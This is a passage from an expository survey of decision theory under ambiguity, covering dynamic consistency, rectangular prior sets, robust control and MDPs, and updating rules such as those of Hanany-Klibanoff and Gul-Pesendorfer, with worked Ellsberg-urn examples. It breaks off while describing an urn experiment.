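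Bastianello and colleagues accept this reversal and attribute it to the ambiguity that the news will create. They also quote a different view, held by Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who would require dynamic consistency only for rankings that ambiguity does not affect. On that view, the government could choose g at the start and still prefer red after "not green", so it would still have a reason to bind itself. The hull removes that reason only because it makes the government start by rejecting a bet that all its original advisers thought twice as likely to win.

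## What does rectangularity cost, and when is it unavailable?

The rectangular hull keeps the urn agent consistent, but it has to be constructed for the news the agent will receive. For some common prior sets, the hull describes a different problem from the one the agent started with.

### One set for one information structure

Suppose the urn agent will learn whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is green. Every original prior gives red a chance of 1/3, and the chance of blue if the ball is not red ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. The original set contains every combination of these beliefs. Epstein and Schneider point out that it is therefore rectangular for this news, while the hull is not.

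An agent that adopted the hull to prepare for news about green can reverse a plan that it would otherwise have kept. For example, bet f pays 1 on red or green, and an alternative pays 1 on red and 0.3 otherwise. Under the hull, the chance of red can be as low as 1/5, so the alternative is worth 0.44 at the start and the agent prefers f, which is worth 0.5. After learning "not red", the agent values a bet on green at 1/4 and would rather have the certain 0.3. Under the original set, the alternative is worth 0.53 at the start, so the agent prefers it both before and after the news.

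*On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games* (Ellis 2018) studies players who each learn something different. Lim applies Ellis's result to a single agent who is unsure about some quantity and will also see data related to it, but might learn either one first. If every data result is possible whatever the quantity is, a set of priors can be rectangular for both orders only if the agent has a single prior about the quantity.

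To see why, suppose a signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the chance of a high state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. To be rectangular for an agent that sees the signal first, the set must include a prior that combines the lowest chance of a "high" signal, 0.38, with the most optimistic belief about the state after each signal. Under that prior, the signal is right only 60 per cent of the time when the state is high, so the hull no longer reflects the signal's known accuracy.

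An agent that doesn't know what it will learn therefore cannot choose one set that suits every case. It could instead treat which news it will receive as part of its uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it hears about green or about red. Under the hull for this larger tree, a bet on red is worth 4/15, compared with 1/3 under the original set and 1/5 under the hull for news about green. This agent is consistent, but it has to list in advance every kind of news it might receive. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that only the contingencies the decision maker envisages matter for consistency. By that standard, an agent can abandon its plan after unforeseen news without being inconsistent.

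### A coin whose bias never changes

Many problems involve a quantity that is unknown but fixed, such as a drug's cure rate. Suppose someone will toss a coin twice, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads, p, is the same for both tosses and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent sees the result of the first toss before the second.

| The bet pays 1 if | Chance of winning | Value with a fixed bias | Value under the hull |
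|---|---|---|---|
| the tosses differ | 2p(1 − p) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| the tosses match | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| both tosses are heads | p² | 0.16 | 0.16 |

At the start, the agent prefers a bet that the tosses will differ to a certain payment of 0.45. After the first toss, the bet wins with probability 1 − p if the toss was heads and p if it was tails. The worst-case probability is 0.4 either way, so the agent now prefers the certain payment.

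The hull removes this reversal by treating the coin like the ambiguous random walk, with separate ambiguity about each toss. Its worst case for the bet gives heads a chance of 0.6 after a first head and 0.4 after a first tail, which no fixed bias can produce. Yanç points out more generally that a fixed parameter links what happens in every period, and that choosing the probabilities separately in each period gives a different model.

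The added pessimism appears only when the worst bias differs from one branch to another. The lowest chance of heads is the worst case at both steps of the bet on two heads, so that bet keeps its value. For other bets, the loss can grow with the number of periods. If a bet on 101 tosses pays 1 each time a toss differs from the one before, it is worth 48 with a fixed bias and 40 under the hull.

Sometimes the hull adds no pessimism about the agent's original options. In Lim's policy example, the expected effect was −t or t with equal probability, with the same unknown t, between 1 and 3, in both cases. Suppose instead that the sizes of the harm and the benefit are separate unknowns, each between 1 and 3. Without a study, the worst case for approving the policy is a harm of 3 and a benefit of 1, which gives an expected effect of −1. With a study that is right three times in four, the worst-case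 expected effect is 0 after a good result and −2 after a bad one, which averages −1, the same as without the study.

Lim proves that, for agents whose priors all agree on how likely each data result is, the hull preserves their original beliefs about the effect exactly when two conditions hold. First, the ambiguity concerns only differences that the data cannot reveal. Second, the agent's beliefs about those differences in one case place no limit on its beliefs in another. A single t violates the second condition because it ties the harm to the benefit. Lim recommends applying the worst-case rule after seeing data only when both conditions hold.

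### Robust control and a shared budget

Robust control starts from a *reference model* q and allows for distributions p near it. A common measure of distance is *relative entropy*,

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. It is 0 when p equals q and rises as they move apart. The prior set contains every p for which R(p‖q) is at most some cap.

All branches of the tree share one cap on relative entropy. Suppose a coin is tossed twice, the coin is fair in the reference model, and the cap is 0.0201. This is just enough to raise the chance of heads on the first toss to 0.6 if the second toss stays fair. Using the whole cap on the second toss after a first head would instead raise the chance of heads there to about 0.64. The hull allows all such changes at once. It therefore contains a distribution with a 0.6 chance of heads on the first toss and a 0.64 chance on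 the second, whatever the first result. The relative entropy of this distribution is about three times the cap.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into macroeconomics, where a central bank, for example, may distrust its own model of the economy. In Epstein and Schneider's account, their method keeps the shared budget and changes how the agent updates:

1. At the start, the agent finds the best plan under the cap and the distribution that is worst for that plan.
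2. After each piece of news, it calculates the relative entropy of that worst distribution from then on. This becomes the new cap.
3. It updates its priors, keeps those within the new cap, and applies the worst-case rule again.

This gives a weaker form of dynamic consistency that covers only comparisons with the original best plan. The agent carries that plan out, but its ranking of the other plans can change. The reasoning resembles that of the early game against the bookie. If the best plan and its worst distribution are in equilibrium, the plan is also the best response to that distribution. The agent keeps this distribution in its set after every piece of news.

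The method makes the agent's later ambiguity depend on payoffs it can no longer receive. Suppose its plan stakes 1 on the second toss if the first is tails, and nothing on the second toss if the first is heads. The worst distribution then uses most of its budget after tails, so on seeing tails the agent considers chances of heads from about 0.36 to 0.64. If the plan had instead staked 10 on the second toss after a first head, with the same average payoff in both branches, most of the budget would be used after heads. On seeing tails, the agent would then consider only chances from about 0.49 to 0.51.

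Epstein and Schneider give a similar example with saving. Two consumers have the same wealth and face the same prices from now on, but they choose differently because prices would have differed in a branch that did not occur. Epstein and Schneider also observe that carrying out one plan is weak evidence for the model, since an agent whose only prior is the worst distribution would choose the same plan. They suggest capping the distance from the reference model separately at each step instead. The resulting set is rectangular, but it no longer limits the total distance.

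### Games in which one player's repair breaks another's

In game theory, Kuhn's theorem implies that players who remember what they have learned and done can get the same results whether they randomize once over complete plans or separately at each decision. For players who maximize expected utility, a plan that is best at the start is therefore also best when the time comes to act. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, show that this fails for players who use the worst-case rule, and that rectangular beliefs cannot always restore it.

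Their first example has two players. Player 1 chooses L, R or O. If player 1 chooses O, player 2 does not move and gets −1. Otherwise, player 2 chooses M or N without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R.

| Player 2's payoff | Player 1 chose L | Player 1 chose R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 |
| N | 101 | 100 |

Player 2 is almost sure that player 1 will choose R, but allows a 5 per cent chance of any other behaviour. Before the game, the worst case for that 5 per cent is that player 1 chooses O, whatever player 2 plans. This makes M worth 95.9 and N worth 94.95, so player 2 plans M. When player 2 gets to move, O is no longer possible and the worst case for M becomes L. M is now worth 95.95 and N is worth 100, so player 2 switches to N.

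A rectangular set prevents this by combining every chance of O with every chance of L given that player 2 moves. Aryal and Stauber add a third player, who moves after O or after R followed by N, without knowing which happened. They assume that players 2 and 3 have the same beliefs about player 1, and that player 3's beliefs about players 1 and 2 are independent.

Suppose the chance that player 1 chooses O is between 0.1 and 0.3, the chance of R otherwise is between 0.8 and 1, and the chance of N is between 0.25 and 0.75. These beliefs are rectangular for player 2. For player 3, the chance of getting to move can be as low as 0.28, and the chance that O happened, given that player 3 moves, can be as high as 0.68. No allowed belief gives both figures. Together they would require a 0.11 chance that R and N follow if player 1 does not choose O, but the lowest allowed is 0.2. Player 3's set is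 therefore not rectangular, so some payoffs would make player 3 reverse a plan.

Enlarging player 3's belief set would restore consistency, but either players 2 and 3 would no longer share beliefs about player 1, or player 3's beliefs about the other two would no longer be independent. Aryal and Stauber suggest instead using consistent planning or studying only games in which the problem does not arise. Mouraviev, Riedel and Sass (2014), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Extensive Form Ellsberg Games*, find that the two ways of randomizing are equivalent only if ambiguous strategies meet a rectangularity condition. *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (2018) gives conditions under which players form rectangular belief sets of their own.

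Ellis finds a stricter limit in games such as auctions, where each player knows their own type but not the others'. If every player is consequentialist and dynamically consistent with respect to their own information, they all act as if they had a single prior about the types. In slides from 2016, Ellis notes that the version of this result for worst-case players with a shared prior set covers most problems in designing auctions and similar mechanisms with at least two participants. A group of worst-case players may therefore have reasons to bind themselves even when each could have avoided the conflict alone.

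### Planning with unknown transition probabilities

In a *Markov decision process*, a planner, such as a robot crossing a warehouse, observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward or penalty, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Planners solve these problems by *dynamic programming*, which starts from the last step and works backward. In the robust version, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and wants the policy with the best worst case over that set.

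Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) made the backward calculation work by assuming the worst probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Planners call this *sa-rectangularity*. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem (2013) studied a weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, in which the probabilities vary independently between states but may be linked across actions within a state. They showed that evaluating a policy under a general set of probabilities is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

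*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how hard planning can be with only two possible sets of transition probabilities. In a simple version, the planner chooses left or right for each of five jobs, which have costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. One of two rules applies to all five jobs, and the planner doesn't know which. The planner incurs the costs of the jobs on the left under one rule and of those on the right under the other.

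If the planner fixes all the choices in advance, the worst-case cost is the larger of the two totals. The costs add up to 30, so the worst-case cost is at least 15, and the planner can achieve 15 by putting 4, 5 and 6 on one side and 7 and 8 on the other. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals is NP-hard. Finding the best policy is therefore also NP-hard, at least for planners who neither randomize nor use what they have seen.

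Making the set rectangular lets the rule change from job to job. The calculation becomes easy, but the answer can become useless.

| Policy | Worst-case cost with one rule throughout | Worst-case cost if the rule can change |
|---|---|---|
| The best choices fixed in advance | 15 | 30 |
| Choices that use what happened on earlier jobs | 4 | 30 |
| A fair coin toss for each job | 15 | 15 (s-rectangular) or 30 (sa-rectangular) |

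If the same rule applies to every job, a planner with a memory can limit its worst case to 4, because the first job reveals the rule. If the rule can change between jobs, the first job reveals nothing about the next. Every policy that doesn't randomize then has a worst case of 30, so the planner has no reason to prefer one of them to another. Tossing a coin helps under s-rectangularity because the worst-case probabilities cannot depend on which action the coin selects.

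Researchers have looked for sets that keep some of these links without making planning too hard. One proposal, *r-rectangularity*, builds the transition probabilities from r components that vary separately. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for such sets even when r is 1, although the original papers had claimed it was tractable. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) finds that rectangular transition probabilities are not enough if the costs are also uncertain and linked across states. Even finding a policy within a certain distance of the best is then NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy meets a set of constraints, such as safety limits, under every allowed transition probability.

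*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness proof does not apply to sets that limit the total distance from a reference model, where distance is measured by a family of standard measures that includes Euclidean distance. Like the cap on relative entropy, this limit is a budget that all states share. The paper also provides the first algorithms for evaluating policies under these sets, which outperform brute-force search in its experiments. A fast exact method may still not exist, but the hardness of general sets is not enough reason for a planner to assume rectangularity here.

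### Penalties in place of a fixed set

An agent with variational preferences adds a penalty c(p) to the expected utility under each distribution p, and values a plan by the lowest total. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, describe the penalty as the price an imagined opponent pays for using p against the agent. They prove that the agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule and the penalties satisfy a *no-gain condition*. Without discounting, the condition for one piece of news is

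c_0(q) = Σ q(G) · c_G(q_G) + min c_0(p).

Here q is any distribution, G is a possible piece of news, and q_G is q updated on G. The penalties are c_0 at the start and c_G after G. The minimum is over every p that gives the news the same probabilities as q. On the right, the opponent chooses the p with the lowest initial penalty, then incurs further penalties for changing the agent's beliefs after the news. The condition requires the total penalty to equal that of choosing q at once, so the opponent cannot gain by changing its plan. When every penalty is zero or infinite, the condition is the same as rectangularity.

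Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences* satisfy this condition. They penalize relative entropy instead of capping it, with c(p) = θR(p‖q) for a reference model q and a positive number θ. The total relative entropy is the relative entropy for the news plus the average relative entropy for what follows. The penalty for changing a probability in one branch therefore doesn't depend on what the opponent does elsewhere, whereas under a cap, changes elsewhere would leave less room for changes in that branch.

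The value of a plan h also has a simple form,

V(h) = −θ ln E_q[exp(−u(h)/θ)].

This ranks plans by the average of −exp(−u(h)/θ) under q, which is ordinary expected utility with a more concave utility function. The agent is therefore consistent, by the law of iterated expectations, but it cannot make the Ellsberg choices in the urn. If it prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, q must give red the higher probability, so it also prefers f to g. The agent still likes to hedge, but its ranking of bets on the colours obeys the sure-thing principle.

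Other penalties can make an agent dynamically inconsistent. Under *mean-variance preferences*, familiar from finance, an agent subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average payoff. Suppose the agent knows every probability and subtracts half the variance. A fair coin toss for 1 or 0 is worth 0.375, so the agent prefers a certain 0.4. Now suppose an earlier fair toss decides whether it gets this choice. If the first toss lands heads, it chooses between the gamble and the 0.4, and if it lands tails, it receives 1.5. Before the first toss, planning to gamble is worth 0.8125 and planning to take the 0.4 is worth 0.799, so the agent plans to gamble. The gamble's higher average narrows the gap between the average payoffs after heads and after tails, which offsets part of the variance that the gamble adds. Once the first toss lands heads, that gap no longer matters, and the agent takes the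 0.4. Maccheroni and colleagues show that these preferences are not dynamically consistent in general.

### Smooth preferences and the general condition

The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, replaces the worst case with an average. The agent assigns a weight to each distribution it considers possible, calculates the plan's expected utility under each, applies a function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average. If φ is concave, low expected utilities affect the average more than high ones, so the agent is ambiguity averse.

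Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, show that this model can produce the urn reversal too. Suppose every division of the sixty blue and green balls is equally likely, the prize is 100, utility is linear and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). Before the agent learns that the ball is not green, g is worth 4.21 and f is worth 4.17. If the agent then updates each distribution but leaves the weights unchanged, g falls to 3.69 and f to 3.98.

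They then ask when any smooth agent can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency for a given piece of news. If φ is smooth and strictly concave and each answer leaves at least two states possible, along with a technical condition on the weights, there are only three cases:

- the agent sees no ambiguity in the news itself;
- it sees no ambiguity in what follows the news;
- φ has the exponential form −k·exp(−γx) + c, with k and γ positive, and the agent's ranking of options after the news does not depend on how likely it thought that news was.

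Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji later proposed valuing plans backward, applying the smooth rule at each step. This guarantees consistency, but outside these three cases, a plan's initial value no longer follows the smooth formula applied to the whole plan. The worst-case rule is more convenient here because applying it backward always gives a worst-case rule with a rectangular set.

The generalized rectangularity of Marinacci and colleagues explains why the exponential form matters. Write I_0 for the agent's rule for whole plans and I_1 for its one-step-ahead rule. When beliefs about each new shock stay the same over time, the condition, leaving out discounting, is

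I_0(u(h)) = I_1(s ↦ I_0(u(h^s))),

where h^s is what remains of plan h after the first shock s. For the coin with a fixed bias, the left side is 0.48 for the bet that the tosses will differ. The right side is 0.4, because the bet is worth 0.4 after either toss and any sensible one-step rule gives a constant its own value. When beliefs can change as the agent learns, the condition becomes a separate equation for each history.

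Marinacci and colleagues assume that preferences are recursive and *monotone*, meaning that the agent prefers a plan that gives a better stream of outcomes in every state. Together, these assumptions imply that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome raises the plan's value by exactly that amount. An exponential φ has this property once we convert its average back into units of utility. The logarithmic φ above does not, because it makes the agent less averse to ambiguity as its payoffs rise. Economists must therefore weaken monotonicity if they want to model investors who worry less about ambiguity as they grow richer and still keep preferences recursive.

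## Can an agent keep to its plan without binding itself?

The urn agent abandons its plan because, after learning "not green", it considers only what can still happen. If it stops doing this, it can keep its original prior set, make the usual Ellsberg choices and still bet on blue when the time comes, without locking in that bet. Its later preferences must then depend on something besides the evidence, such as the plan it made, the options it turned down or the payoff it would have received on green.

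### Updating only the priors that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, start from a narrow requirement. When news arrives that the agent had planned for, its plan must still be at least as good as any available alternative that pays the same in the events the news has excluded. They meet this requirement by choosing which priors the agent updates:

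1. Find the priors under which the plan has at least as high an expected utility as every such alternative.
2. Note the lowest value that any of these priors gives to the rest of the plan after the news.
3. Update every original prior that gives the rest of the plan at least this value, and drop the others.

When green pays 1, the agent plans to bet on blue. Blue is at least as good a bet as red if the urn holds 30 or more blue balls, so the agent drops the priors with fewer than 30. When green pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and drops the priors with more than 30 blue balls.

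| Green pays | Plan | Blue balls the agent still allows for | Value of red after "not green" | Value of blue after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | 30 to 45 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 0 | red | 15 to 30 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The agent carries out its plan in both cases. A likelihood threshold of 0.8 also leaves the priors with 30 to 45 blue balls, but it does so regardless of what green pays, so it cannot keep the agent to both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff show that if the original set of priors is rectangular, their agent drops none of them and updates prior by prior.

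The two ranges in the table share one urn, the one with exactly 30 blue balls. An agent that considered only that urn would be indifferent between red and blue, so it could follow either plan without remembering which it had made. This stops working if the agent can also take a sure payoff of 6/11 when the ball is not green. Its plans at the start stay the same, but the ranges no longer share an urn. To carry out the plan to bet on blue, the agent must now consider only urns with 36 to 45 blue balls, and to carry out the plan to bet on red, only urns with 15 to 25.

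The agent must also remember which options it had. Suppose green pays 1 under either bet, and the alternative to the plain bet on blue is a bolder bet that pays 1.9 on blue and loses 0.5 on red. With linear utility, the bolder plan is worth 0.65 at the start and the plain one 2/3, so the agent still plans the plain bet. If it then keeps only the urns with 30 or more blue balls, the bolder bet is worth 0.7 after "not green" and the plain one 0.5, so the agent abandons its plan. To stay with the plain bet, it has to keep at least one urn with 16 or fewer blue balls, but it had to drop such urns to avoid switching to red. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule for replacing one prior set with another can always protect a worst-case agent's plans unless the rule takes account of the available options.

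Even then, the rule protects only the plan the agent chose. They also prove that no such rule can always preserve the agent's ranking of the options it rejected, or always keep a strictly best plan strictly best. For instance, if the agent keeps only the urns with 30 to 45 blue balls, it is indifferent between betting on blue and tossing a coin between the colours, although it valued these plans at 2/3 and 7/12 before the news. It could break this tie by dropping a few more urns.

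*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to other models, including the smooth model. In that model, the agent can change the weights on its distributions instead of dropping any. Suppose the urn holds either 20 or 40 blue balls, the agent gives these equal weight, and φ(x) = −exp(−x). After "not green", Bayes' rule lowers the weight on 20 blue balls to 0.42. The paper's rule sets it at 0.46 if the agent had planned to bet on red and at 0.38 if it had planned to bet on blue. These small shifts are enough for the agent to follow whichever plan it made. The result also doesn't depend on the order in which the agent learns the facts.

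### Remembering what green would have paid

Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a more direct method in 1993. After the news, the agent still compares whole plans using its original set of priors, and it counts the payoff it would have received in the events the news ruled out. If green would have paid 1, betting on blue is worth 2/3 and betting on red is worth 1/2, as at the start, so the agent bets on blue. If green would have paid nothing, betting on red is worth 1/3 and betting on blue is worth 1/6, so it bets on red.

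The same update is central to infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in AI alignment research. Its agents maximize worst-case value over sets of environments. An agent is usually much simpler than the world it acts in, so it cannot include an exact description of that world among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst case consistent with those features.

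To update, the agent stores two things for each distribution in its set. One is the weight on each outcome that is still possible, which it doesn't rescale to add up to 1. The other is a number, the expected payoff from the events that did not happen. For the urn, when green would have paid 1, the two extreme priors become:

| Blue balls | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Carried over from green | Total for a bet on red | Total for a bet on blue |
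|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| 45 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The lowest totals are 1/2 for red and 2/3 for blue. The carried-over number replaces the hedge that the agent otherwise loses on hearing "not green". Without that number, the unscaled weights would favour red, with 1/3 against 1/6 for blue.

The agent can rescale these values so that a certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 1 is worth 1. Let E be the event it has learned and k the payoff it would have received outside E, and write V(h, k) for the initial value of a plan that pays h inside E and k outside. The value of h after the news is then

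[V(h, k) − V(0, k)] / [V(1, k) − V(0, k)].

When green would have paid 1, this gives (2/3 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) = 3/5 for blue and 2/5 for red, the same values as maximum-likelihood updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that, for a large class of prior sets that includes this one, maximum-likelihood updating amounts to assuming that the excluded events would have paid the best possible prize. For the urn, that assumption is true when green pays 1 and false when it pays nothing, which is why the maximum-likelihood agent kept its plan in the first case and broke it in the second.

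But likelihoods don't always help. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says; after heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the coin lands, always saying "tails" has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that landed. If the coin then lands heads, the agent has no reason to drop either environment, because both gave heads the same probability, and each answer now has a worst case of 0. If the agent also counts the reward it expected from tails, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, the worst case is again 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads".

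An agent that counts forgone payoffs doesn't need to remember its other options. It prefers the plain bet on blue both to red and to the bolder bet, because it compares each pair as it did at the start. But it is no longer an ordinary worst-case agent with a set of beliefs about red and blue. An ordinary agent changes its worst case at the point where red and blue pay the same. The agent that counts forgone payoffs assumes 45 blue balls if blue pays less than the forgone 1, and 15 if it pays more, whatever red pays. Hanany and Klibanoff think it would be odd for a model to lose, after the news, the properties that recommended it before, so they choose which priors to update instead. Infra-Bayesianism allows the change, and its definition of a belief includes an extra number to account for forgone payoffs.

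### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such agents let irrelevant sunk costs affect their decisions. For example, two people know the same facts about the urn and have just heard that the ball is not green. One holds a ticket that would have paid 1 if the ball were green. The ticket is now worthless, and both people face the same choice between red and blue, but the ticket holder bets on blue and the other person bets on red.

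Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the two people also disagree about the urn. One thinks it holds at least 30 blue balls and the other thinks it holds at most 30, though both have seen the same evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of beliefs and see no independent reason for a rational person to do it. There would be a reason if a bookie filled the urn before the draw, but a worthless ticket is not evidence about what an ordinary urn contains.

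Siniscalchi generally defends ambiguity-averse choice against these critics, but he shares some of their misgivings here. He worries that the same evidence can leave an agent facing different amounts of ambiguity in different decision trees. For example, the number of blue balls the agent considers possible depends on the certain payment it could take after "not green". If the payment is 1/2, the agent allows for 30 to 45 blue balls. As the payment rises to 3/5, the range narrows until only 45 is left, so an agent that knew very little about the urn becomes certain of its contents because it declined a good offer.

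The method of forgone payoffs avoids the complaint about beliefs, because the agent continues to treat every number of blue balls from 15 to 45 as possible. But the colour it bets on still depends on the worthless ticket.

Siniscalchi himself answers the charge of distortion by saying that a person who follows Hanany and Klibanoff's approach is supposed to let past choices matter, so the complaint only expresses the critics' taste. This shows that the approach is coherent but gives no reason to adopt it. Hanany and Klibanoff's reason is that an agent choosing an update rule in advance would choose one of theirs, because no other kind does better by the agent's initial standard. They also follow Mark Machina, who argued in 1989 that forgone payoffs can still be relevant. If an agent valued the payoffs on green and blue together at the start because each made up for the other, treating them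 separately after the news would misrepresent what it cared about.

The comparison with sunk costs is imperfect. People who sit through a bad film because they paid for it usually do worse by the standard they had when they bought the ticket, whereas the urn agent does worse by its original standard if it ignores a hedge that can no longer pay. This is a good argument for someone choosing a rule before the draw, but a much weaker one for someone who has already heard "not green" and wants to know why the hedge should still count. That person would have to accept the initial evaluation as the one that matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

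### Which news did the agent expect?

Hill keeps consequentialism but argues that only the contingencies an agent envisages matter, and that economists have therefore been applying dynamic consistency to the wrong decision trees. Choosing g over f at the start is a plan to bet on blue after hearing "not green" only if the agent expects that it may hear exactly that. Hill's example of an investor waiting for the results of a drug trial has the same structure as the urn.

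Suppose the urn agent thinks it may hear nothing or may hear whether the ball is green. It still prefers blue if it hears nothing and red if it hears "not green". Neither bet is at least as good as the other after every message, so the agent may prefer blue at the start without being inconsistent.

We can calculate its initial values by combining its later values, as with a rectangular set. If there is a 2/3 chance that it hears nothing, always betting on blue is worth

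(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(4/9) ≈ 0.59,

where 4/9 is the value of g under the rectangular hull. Always betting on red is worth 0.50. The best plan is to bet on blue after silence and on red after "not green", which is worth about 0.61. The agent will carry out this plan, so a lock would be no use to it. If green pays nothing, it prefers red at the start, so it makes both of the usual Ellsberg choices.

Hill proves that such combinations always satisfy dynamic consistency in this sense, but they can conflict with what the agent knows. The investor has solid evidence that the chance of a regular result is 1/3, yet the prior set in Hill's worked example lets this chance vary from 0.28 to 0.47.

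An agent may also know for certain that it will hear whether the ball is green, as the urn agent does. If such an agent is dynamically consistent, its initial set must be rectangular, as in Epstein and Schneider's theorem. Hill concludes that an economist who finds that someone's set isn't rectangular should suspect that this person is planning for a different tree. This gives a new justification for rectangularity, as the condition that fits an agent which understands what it is about to learn. But Hill's argument doesn't justify the original plan, because a person who understands the tree and still prefers g to f is inconsistent by Hill's standard too.

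Hill applies the same idea to agents that refuse free information. Choosing to hear some news changes what the agent expects to believe later, so it may also change what the agent believes now. Hill proves that an agent welcomes the news in every decision problem exactly when the set of priors it would have if it accepted lies inside the set it would have if it declined. On this view, an agent refuses only if accepting the news would make it lose other information. For example, an agent that expects to hear whether the ball is red might be offered the chance to hear whether it is green. The agent has no reason to refuse if it would hear both messages, since it would then learn the exact colour, but it may reasonably decline if the new message would replace the old one.

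This explanation is harder to apply when the urn agent expects no news and someone offers to tell it whether the ball is green. Any rectangular set for that news that fits inside the original prior set contains only one prior, because each number of blue balls gives a different chance of red after "not green". So the agent would have to stop being ambiguity averse about the urn to welcome the news in every problem. It is unclear what other information the agent would lose by listening, except perhaps its certainty that 30 of the balls are red.

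### When the order of events matters

In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) keep consequentialism and value every plan by working backward. They drop reduction, the assumption that a plan is equivalent to the payoffs it produces. Their agent can care about the order in which it learns things, even if it has nothing to decide in between.

Gul and Pesendorfer begin with a fair coin and a ball drawn from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays 1 if the ball is blue and the coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. If the agent sees the ball first, it has an even chance of winning whatever the colour, so the bet is worth 1/2. If the agent sees the coin first, it is betting on the colour of a ball from an unknown urn, so the bet is worth less. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that most work on ambiguity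 already relies on this difference, because otherwise people could remove ambiguity by tossing a coin before they chose a bet.

Their rule, *updating by proxy*, starts from the part of the agent's belief that it cannot divide between states. The urn agent knows of 30 red balls, at least 15 blue ones and at least 15 green ones, which leaves 30 that could be blue or green. When it expects to hear whether the ball is green, it divides these equally between the two colours. The resulting proxy urn has 30 balls of each colour. The agent uses the proxy to form its beliefs after the news, so on hearing "not green" it values both red and blue at 1/2. For the chance of the news itself, it still uses the worst case in the original set, which for these bets is 15 green balls. At the start, f and g are therefore both worth

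(1/6)(1) + (5/6)(1/2) = 7/12.

This agent, like Hanany and Klibanoff's, updates only some of its priors, in this case the one with 30 blue balls. But which priors it keeps depends only on the news it expects, not on its plan or options. The person with the worthless ticket and the person without it would therefore agree about the urn and value the bets the same way.

The rule also ensures that not all news can be bad. In another example, a fair draw picks one of two urns, and the agent bets that it is the first. Each urn holds 12 balls. The first has at least 4 red and 2 green, and the second has at least 4 green and 2 red. The colors of the other 6 balls in each urn are unknown. The agent then sees a ball from the chosen urn. With prior-by-prior updating, the value of the bet falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if the ball is red and to 1/6 if it is green. With proxies, the agent treats the first urn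 as having 7 red balls and the second as having 5, so the value rises to 7/12 after red and falls to 5/12 after green.

Dividing the unknown balls equally is the least convincing step, because the result depends on how the agent lists the states. If it counts light blue and dark blue as separate states, it assigns two thirds of the 30 undivided balls to blue. The proxy urn then has 35 blue balls and 25 green ones, and after learning that the ball is not green, the agent prefers blue to red. Gul and Pesendorfer note that dropping their symmetry condition would allow unequal weights, but the agent would then need some other way to choose them.

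Under this rule, the agent also stops making the Ellsberg choices when it expects to hear about green, because it is then indifferent between red and blue whatever green pays. Locking in blue is worth nothing to the agent, because the expected news lowers the value of g from 2/3 to 7/12 whether or not the agent can change its bet. But it would still pay up to 1/12 not to hear the news.

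## Do ambiguity-averse people behave inconsistently, and do they foresee it?

People who make the usual Ellsberg choices have to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism once they learn whether the ball is green. In experiments, most of them give up dynamic consistency. It is less clear whether they foresee the reversal, because the two studies of this question had opposite results.

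### One urn, four questions

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, offered 90 people in Mannheim, all but one of them students, bets on a bucket of 30 balls. Ten balls were yellow and the other 20 were blue or green in unknown proportions, so yellow corresponds to red in the urn example. Each winning bet paid €4, and each subject answered four questions:

1. Would you rather bet on "yellow or green" or on "blue or green"?
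2. Would you rather bet on yellow or on blue?
3. What would you choose in question 1 if you learned that the ball was not green?
4. What would you choose in question 2 if you learned that the ball was not green?

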